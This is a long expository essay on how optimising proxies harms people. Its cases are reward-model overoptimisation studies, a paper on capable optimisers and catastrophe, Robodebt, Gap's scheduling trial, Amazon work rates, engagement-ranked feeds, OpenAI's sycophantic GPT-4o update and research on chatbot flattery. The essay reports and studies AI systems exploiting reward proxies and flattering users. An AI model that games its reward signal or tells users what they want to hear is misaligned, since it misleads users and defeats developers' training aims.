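For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more human judgements than they could afford to buy, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

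One method of optimisation, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the answers from those of the original chatbot by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and for best-of-n it is

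KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so 1,000 answers give about 5.9 and 60,000 give about 10. With d = √KL, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score goes on rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still fitted. They also noted that simple noise of the regressional kind could not explain the fall.

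Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more. A penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. The gold model was also a proxy for people, so these experiments measured how the two models' scores diverged rather than any effect on people.

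Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline in these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. A correction for long answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. Between 2023 and 2025, other researchers reduced the damage by using groups of reward models or deliberately pessimistic scores.

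Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much the true quality of answers varies, K is the KL divergence that the designers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Suppose p is 1 per cent. With 600 comparisons, the gain can be at most 2.3σ, and with 300,000 it can be at most 4.2σ. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore does not even double the limit. Moving the chatbot further than the data supports adds nothing to the limit and risks over-optimisation.

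Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. As in the earlier work, no people judged the answers. Across ten combinations of model size, noise and method, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

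In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine what might happen with much more capable systems. They accept that most known cases in which a system exploits its objective have been benign. They are concerned with fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They compare a robot that acts at random with an extremely capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal. The random robot would probably fall over and lie there, while the capable one might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two robots' levels of performance.

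They argue that a sufficiently capable system will tend towards catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want, but that limiting its capability by the right amount can make it both safe and useful. Their argument depends heavily on the assumption that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless to people, so an optimiser with a slightly wrong target is likely to miss the few good ones. It also concerns a system that finds the best possible strategy for its objective, which is a much stronger optimiser than best-of-n.

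### One omission, many decisions

An omission can also do harm through repetition, without strong optimisation. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20 per cent. Suitable applicants get two wrong rejections on average in both cases, but with the shared program a fifth of them get ten and the rest get none. Even a better shared program that wrongly rejected only 10 per cent would shut one suitable applicant in ten out of all ten jobs.

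The variance of an average shows the same thing. If n decisions each have an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With 100 independent decisions, the correlation ρ is 0 and the variance falls to 0.01σ². If ρ is 0.3, the variance falls only to about 0.31σ², and more decisions cannot bring it below 0.3σ². A program that omits caring for a relative will omit it in all 400 councils that buy the program.

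Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called this "algorithmic monoculture" in a 2021 paper, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. A single crop is vulnerable to an unexpected disease, much as the German spruce plantations were to storms and insects. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing a program can do harm even without such a shock. Firms competing for the same applicants can make worse hires overall with a shared program than with their own separate methods, even if the program is more accurate than any one firm's method. If one firm hires the program's top-ranked applicant, the next firm has to take the second-ranked one without any fresh judgement of the people who are left.

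A shared program is easier to repair because one change corrects it everywhere, as the manufacturer of the hospital program showed when it tested a new target. But somebody has to notice the mistake first. If nine employers reject an applicant and a tenth hires her and finds her excellent, the nine have some evidence that they were wrong. If all ten reject her because of the same missing field, nobody finds out how well she would have done.

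## Efficiency models in welfare offices and workplaces

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a faulty calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme used fixed rules and no machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. The error continued even though government lawyers had doubted that the calculation was legal before the scheme began, and people were criticising it publicly by the end of 2016.

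A system like this can cause harm because its model leaves out something important, because the organisation's aim conflicts with people's interests, or because somebody removed the checks that would have caught a mistake. These causes have different remedies. A better formula, for example, will not help much if managers already know about the harm and accept it.

### Dividing by 26

An Australian's benefit for each fortnight depends on what that person earned in the same fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The tax office had its own figures from employers, but they covered the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out how the department compared the two:

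1. It took the person's employment income for the year from the tax records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person did not manage this, it treated the difference as income and demanded repayment.

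Suppose Maria earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she receives benefits and correctly reports that she has earned nothing. The program calculates

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

and concludes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 when she was on benefits. To see how this becomes a debt, take a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Then

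benefit due = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150

apparent debt = (600 − 150) × 13 = A$5,850

Maria owes nothing. The average is also wrong for July to December, when it is A$1,000 too low, so the errors in her income cancel out over the year. But she was not claiming benefits in those months, so the error there does not offset the false debt.

The calculation is correct for someone with steady wages. If a man earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported no income, he owed money, and the program would detect the debt. Some of the scheme's debts could therefore be genuine, which made the false ones harder to spot in the totals.

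Many people on benefits do not have steady wages. Peter Whiteford wrote a report on averaging for the public inquiry into the scheme. In his Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he pointed out that students were especially likely to get a wrong result because Australia's tax year and academic year do not coincide. For example, a student who claims benefits until December and starts a full-time job in January has Maria's income pattern in reverse.

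Tax records made years of earnings legible, in James Scott's sense, to a department that had no record of when people earned the money. The department left recipients to supply the dates. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. Someone who had lost them, or had moved and never saw the department's letter, could end up with a debt. Treating missing evidence this way resembles SHRDLU's closed-world assumption, except that SHRDLU had complete records and the department knew it did not.

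### Who knew, and when

In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, obtained legal advice that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015, along with 50 others from the same area of government. The inquiry found that the proposal document did not mention averaging or the legal problem, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's account. The ministers, who were also working from a summary, approved the proposal on 25 March.

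Criticism was so widespread by the end of 2016 that the department paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, but Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman. After the Ombudsman's finding, the department restarted the scheme.

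People also appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal rejected averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued. The tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at this level, so a successful appeal did little to help other people. The department stopped only after the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

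In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

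### What Robodebt cost

The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). Some took out loans, sold their cars or spent their savings to pay within weeks (RNZ, 2023). The royal commission into the scheme heard from the mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that at least three suicides appeared to result from the notices (The Daily Aus, *‘Crude and cruel’*). The commission wrote in its final report that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

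In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had collected and to pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. It also cancelled unpaid debts. Money magazine reports in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that 54 per cent of recipients got less than A$300 in interest and a quarter got less than A$50.

A second settlement, announced in September 2025, provides A$475 million in compensation for the harm itself. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the total at A$548.5 million, including A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payments. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, and those who choose an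 individual assessment will be paid from mid-2028.

The scheme failed even as a way to save money. The government had introduced it in a package that was supposed to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Money magazine puts the cost to government agencies at A$971 million. Adding the interest and the new compensation gives

971 + 112 + 475 = A$1,558 million

without counting the money the government returned. The comparison is rough, because the planned savings covered the whole package, but it is clear that the unlawful debts did not pay for themselves.

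### The formula or the missing checks

Averaging produced the false debts, and a program with a record of each fortnight's wages would have avoided most of them. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday. Staff checks could also have limited the damage. Before 2015, staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payroll records. By late 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. An official who called Maria's old employer would have learned in a few minutes that she had left in December.

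The desire for savings helps to explain why the department automated a method that people within government had reason to think was unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) quotes Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, criticising the lengths to which public servants had gone to help ministers find savings. A summary by DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, repeats her finding that welfare fraud was tiny, although ministers had long given a different impression. Still, a government can recover overpayments lawfully, and one that wanted to save money had good reason to avoid a scheme like this.

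The evidence is strongest for the failure of checks. Honest advice to Cabinet, an accurate answer to the Ombudsman or a proper response to the tribunal could each have stopped the scheme, even if the formula had stayed the same. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also support this explanation. By a simple count, 27 of the 57 concern legal advice, government lawyers, administrative review or the Ombudsman, and only two directly concern rules for automated decisions. But the failed checks and the wish for savings are partly connected, because officials under pressure to find savings had a reason to keep bad news from the people who could stop them.

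### Scheduling by forecast

Shops use software to decide how many people should work at each hour of the week. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical method. A company's finance department looks up a store's sales or visitor count for the same week of the previous year, and an algorithm adjusts the figure for factors such as recent trends and the weather. A second algorithm converts the forecast into hours of work. The software assigns hours to full-time staff first, then divides the rest among part-timers who have said they are available.

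In a simple version, the software has to

minimise wage × total hours

while keeping, at every hour of the day,

staff on duty ≥ expected customers / customers one person can serve

Suppose a store had 4,000 visitors in the same week last year and business has since fallen by 5 per cent, so the forecast is 3,800. At one hour of work for every ten visitors, the store needs 380 hours. Two full-timers work 80 of them, which leaves 300 for 20 part-timers, or 15 hours each. If the forecast for the following week is 20 per cent lower, the store needs 304 hours. The full-timers keep their 80, and the part-timers get 224, or about 11 hours each. A 20 per cent fall in expected customers reduces the part-timers' pay by about 25 per cent.

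Neither line of this model includes the rest of a worker's week, when they might need to arrange childcare, attend a class or work a second job. Before 2015, Gap, an American clothing company, also used on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they began. A parent with such a shift had to find a babysitter for work that might not happen. In a representative American survey from 2016 that Williams and colleagues cite, 80 per cent of hourly workers said their hours varied from week to week, by an average of 38 per cent of their usual hours. Forty per cent knew their schedule a week or less ahead.

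Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, surveyed tens of thousands of hourly shop and restaurant workers at large American companies. Those with unstable schedules slept worse, were less happy and had more psychological distress. These outcomes were more strongly associated with unstable schedules than with low pay. Lost income accounted for part of the association, but conflict between work and the rest of life accounted for more. Harknett and Schneider (2020), in *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health*, add that parents with such schedules have more complicated and informal childcare and their young children have more behavioural problems.

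These are associations from surveys. People whose lives are already difficult may be less likely to get jobs with regular hours, and tired or unhappy workers may describe the same schedule more harshly. But it is plausible that the schedules themselves cause harm, since a worker who finishes late one night and starts early the next morning has less time to sleep.

### Testing the model at Gap

Schneider and Harknett describe unstable schedules as a way of moving risk from companies to workers. A company might agree but say it has no choice, because the number of customers varies and a shop that pays idle staff will lose money. Williams, Lambert and their colleagues tested that claim with a randomised trial at Gap.

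The trial ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. The researchers had developed their methods in three of these stores, which stayed in the treatment group, and assigned the other 25 at random. This gave 19 treatment stores and 9 control stores. Gap had just ended on-call shifts and begun to require two weeks' notice of schedules in all its American stores, so the trial could not measure the effects of those changes. It tested five further ones:

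- an app that let staff swap shifts and let managers offer extra ones
- standard times for shifts to start and end
- more regular days and times for each worker
- an informal promise of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-timers
- extra staff at certain times, in the 13 treatment stores where sales data suggested that they would help

Gap's software went on producing schedules as before, and managers in the treatment stores often overrode them.

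The schedules became only a little more stable. The share of shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the published time was 46 per cent in weeks without the changes and 41 per cent in weeks with them. The average worker did not get more hours, although about half of the part-timers wanted more. The trial therefore did little for people whose main problem was too little pay.

Sales rose all the same. The 2018 report gave an increase of 7 per cent in median sales and 5 per cent in sales per hour of work. Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, the peer-reviewed version, reported a smaller rise in sales of 3.3 per cent, with 1.8 per cent fewer hours of work. Since productivity here means sales divided by hours, the change is

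1.033 / 0.982 ≈ 1.05

or about 5 per cent, in line with the first report. The 2022 figures are the safer ones to use, because they compare all the stores assigned to the changes with the control stores, however well each manager carried the changes out.

### The costs that payroll did not show

Better schedules seem to have raised sales partly by keeping experienced workers. Total staff turnover did not fall, but fewer long-serving workers left the treatment stores. Managers said people who came in at regular times knew where the stock was and were late less often, because they could catch the same bus every day. One manager who used to spend three or four hours writing a schedule now needed an hour and a half. The software's objective included none of these effects. Head office saw the payroll every week but did not record how long managers spent correcting schedules or how many customers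 left without finding their size.

Gap's incentives made the omission worse. If a store used more hours than its budget allowed, head office emailed the whole district with that store highlighted in red. Nobody sent a similar email about customers who had walked out. The store managers were in much the same position as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who neglected care when the owner rewarded speed.

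The reply that customers force companies to use unstable schedules was also mostly wrong at Gap. Changes in the number of visitors explained only 30 per cent of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed promotions at the last minute and gave them poor information about deliveries. A better forecast of customer numbers would not have helped the store that prepared for 250 boxes and received 11, or the one that had four days' notice of a visit by company leaders and added 100 to 150 hours of work to get ready.

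The trial was limited to one company, and two store managers declined to take part. The changes were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown. Some stores had extra staff, which could have raised sales even if regular hours had no effect, though the extra staff cost only about $31,200 across the trial, compared with an estimated $2.9 million in additional revenue. The researchers reported revenue, not profit, and could not determine exactly how much time managers spent on the changes.

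Even so, the trial is unusually good evidence that the simplified model was a cause of the harm. Gap wanted to make money throughout, and its stores made more when managers took account of things the software left out, so the company's aim did not require schedules as unstable as the ones it had been using. Checks on the software mattered too. Managers had always been able to edit the schedules, but strict budgets and the software itself made this difficult. One manager complained that the system did not save where she placed people according to their skills.

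The researchers expected more stable schedules to raise profits only up to a point, beyond which a shop would lose more from inflexible staffing than it gained. If a company's workers still sleep badly at that point, a more complete model of its profits will give it no reason to make their schedules more stable.

### Work rates in warehouses

In many warehouses, workers scan every item they pick or pack. Software can calculate each person's rate and the gaps between scans, and managers can warn or dismiss people who fall behind. Documents from a 2019 labour dispute showed that Amazon's system could generate warnings and dismissals automatically, although the company said supervisors could override them. If the standard is based on co-workers' speed, it rises when everyone works faster.

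In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published an investigation of Amazon called *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. They found that the company's warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They described an internal study from 2020, Project Soteria, which linked the speed of work to injuries and recommended that Amazon stop disciplining people for missing their rates, but the company did not adopt the recommendation.

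Amazon said that the report was wrong on the facts and relied on selective, outdated information. It said that a second internal team had reviewed Project Soteria and found its analysis invalid, and it denied having fixed quotas. Amazon compares itself with other very large warehouses, but the committee's staff objected that Amazon's own sites dominate that group. Later that month, Amazon settled a federal case about strain injuries at ten sites by paying $145,000 and agreeing to company-wide safety measures.

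*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe ones. Robots can spare workers walking and heavy lifting but leave them repeating the same few movements faster, and a work rate measures that pace but not the strain on their shoulders.

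If the committee's account is right, the main cause at Amazon was the company's aims rather than its simplified model, because it had an estimate of how speed affected injuries and decided not to slow down. But if Amazon is right about the second review, it had no reliable estimate to act on, and the committee's case is weaker. Outside researchers could settle much of this with records that link each worker's rate to later injuries, but Amazon has not published them.

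## Engagement and approval as stand-ins for well-being

Nobody pays people to scroll through social media, so a company that runs a feed can argue that its users come back because they get something out of it. If so, engagement, meaning actions such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, is a reasonable proxy for how much good the feed does them. Engagement is also profitable. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that most social media revenue comes from advertising, so platforms need people to stay and look at ads.

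### How a ranking system orders a feed

The system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, watch its video and so on. The system multiplies each probability p by a weight w that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

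score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, published its weights that spring. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an unofficial guide, gives 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", had a weight of −74. With invented probabilities for two posts, the formula gives:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
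| A cousin's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.150 + 0.135 = 0.285 |
| A stranger's insult to the user's party | 5% | 6% | 0.025 + 0.810 = 0.835 |

The user is six times as likely to like the photo, but the insult scores almost three times as high. If the model also predicts a 1 per cent chance that she will click "not interested" on the insult, the insult's score falls by 0.74 and the photo ranks first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets users improve their feeds by spending a little time on it. Users who never click the button benefit less.

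X released newer code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. A model based on Grok, the company's chatbot, now makes the predictions, but X says the final score is still a weighted combination of them.

In this ontology, a user is a record of her past actions and of facts such as which accounts and topics she follows and which posts she has seen. A furious reply and a grateful one are both recorded as replies. The record does not include why she replied, how she felt an hour later, or whether she had planned to be asleep by then.

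Many platforms ask some users questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and train a model to predict the answers. But answers are much rarer than clicks, so engagement still dominates the ranking.

### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, which is what a reverse-chronological feed would show. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and answered questions about every one.

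The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 means that a randomly chosen tweet from the ranked feed would score higher than one from the chronological feed about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the feeds did not differ.

| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
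|---|---|
| The author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| The author was hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| The tweet made the reader angry | +0.27 |
| The tweet made the reader happy | +0.12 |
| The reader felt better about the other side | −0.17 |
| The reader wanted tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| The reader wanted tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed as a whole, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so time spent on the site was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

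Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, −1 if not and 0 if indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. Asking people what they want can therefore also distort a feed, since many evidently do not mind insults aimed at their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

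In the audit, there were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The audit did not measure how people's lives were going, and a tweet that makes someone angry for a moment may have no effect on that.

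### Likes, replies and values

The actions that the formula rewards may be part of the trouble. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 American X users from September and October 2024. They asked participants how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They then compared each participant's ranking of the values with the ranking in that participant's feed. A negative correlation means that the two rankings tend to be opposed.

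The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated negatively with users' own values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second sample, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation between replying and fit was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to argue. Only about 7 in 100 of these actions were replies. But with a weight 27 times that of a like, those 7 replies count about twice as much as the other 93 actions, if those are all likes. An algorithm that learns from replies could show a user more of what she objects to, and she would then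 reply to that as well.

Epstein and colleagues say that this loop still needs a causal test. Their evidence on individual behaviour is also thin, with 961 labelled actions by 149 people. If 7 per cent of those actions were replies, the finding about replies is based on fewer than 70 replies.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

To find out how a ranking affects people, researchers have to change it for some users and not others. Academics working with Meta did this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election and published the first results in 2023. In one experiment they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and in another they removed reshared posts. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues described a third experiment, in which they reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about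 one-third for roughly 23,000 Facebook users.

The changes considerably affected what people saw, and the chronological feed also reduced how much they used the platforms. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes over periods of up to three months. This is strong evidence against the idea that adjusting one person's feed for a few months will change that person's politics.

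These three experiments are weaker evidence about what ranking has done over the years. The participants had already used ranked feeds for a long time, and everybody else continued to use them, so politicians and publishers still had the same reasons to write provocative posts. The experiments were also mainly about politics, and a feed that doesn't change how a person votes could still make her sleep an hour less.

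In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was off. Neither switch significantly affected partisanship or dislike of the other party.

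Gauthier and colleagues also asked about life satisfaction and found no significant effect. The ranked feed increased use without a measurable gain in well-being, which counts against treating use as a measure of well-being. But only 1,206 people had started on the chronological feed, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

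A larger trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested for such effects over six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. It used a browser extension to compare ways of ranking Facebook, Reddit and X feeds among 9,386 people. Some kept the normal ranking, and the rest got one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news.

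With the five alternatives combined, participants' dislike of the other party relative to their own fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party, the gap narrowed by 1.5 points. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. Since the trial could detect very small changes in polarisation, it would probably have detected a large effect on well-being.

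The results for X suggest that its engagement ranking was not the best one available for keeping people on the site, at least on desktop computers, the only place the extension worked. The alternative feeds made people slightly less hostile but also slightly less pleased with the platform, and their well-being stayed about the same.

Northwestern University (2026) described an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment.

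All these experiments compare one feed with another. If an angry feed and a calm one keep someone up equally late, the comparison will not show the lost sleep.

### The GPT-4o update

A chatbot company can ask users directly for approval, as OpenAI does with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under many of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI used these clicks in training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

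OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers choose how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed the use of memory and newer information. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

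OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a small example shows how this can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of a and the main signal has the remaining 1 − a, then

honest answer = 0.8(1 − a) + 0.4a = 0.8 − 0.4a

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − a) + 0.9a = 0.6 + 0.3a

Training favours the honest answer as long as a is below about 0.29. Two different changes that would each raise a from 0.20 to 0.25 look harmless separately, but together they raise it to 0.30, which is enough for training to favour flattery. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.

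Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like the new model in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers had been discussing the risk. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the evaluations and the user trial, despite the testers' impressions.

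The user trial could not settle the matter because it measured approval, which the new signal also rewarded. Users also click right after the answer. Someone who asks whether to quit her job may be pleased with an enthusiastic yes and regret it three months later, when she is unlikely to go back and change her rating. The ratings also leave out her family, who have to live with the decision too.

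OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the second, it said it would add tests for sycophancy, invite some users to try models before release, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI still considered such feedback often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

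The new rule about blocking launches addresses the decision to release the update, because testers' doubts must now be formally considered alongside the numbers. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy for well-being than a click, but it is still reported by the user, and a person can be satisfied for years with advice she never recognises as bad.

### Chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI later wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It is hard to tell from usage records whether such conversations help lonely people, because loneliness may also be the reason people talk to a chatbot.

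*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more emotional dependence on it.

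That result is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The random assignment shows only how the different kinds of chatbot and conversation compare, and those differences were less clear. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether having one makes people lonelier.

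In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with other activities. People felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. The improvement was about as large as from talking to another person and larger than from watching videos. A further study found that the relief recurred over a week.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A conversation with a chatbot can make someone less lonely that evening, and a habit of such conversations can replace phone calls to friends. Testing this would require randomly assigning people a chatbot companion or none and following them for many months. A company that measures only how people feel at the end of each conversation would detect the relief but not any loss of friends.

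### Flattering answers

The effects of flattery are easier to test, because researchers can change a chatbot's answers and leave everything else the same. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common flattery is. The 11 language models they tested endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often, on average, than people did. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side about half the time.

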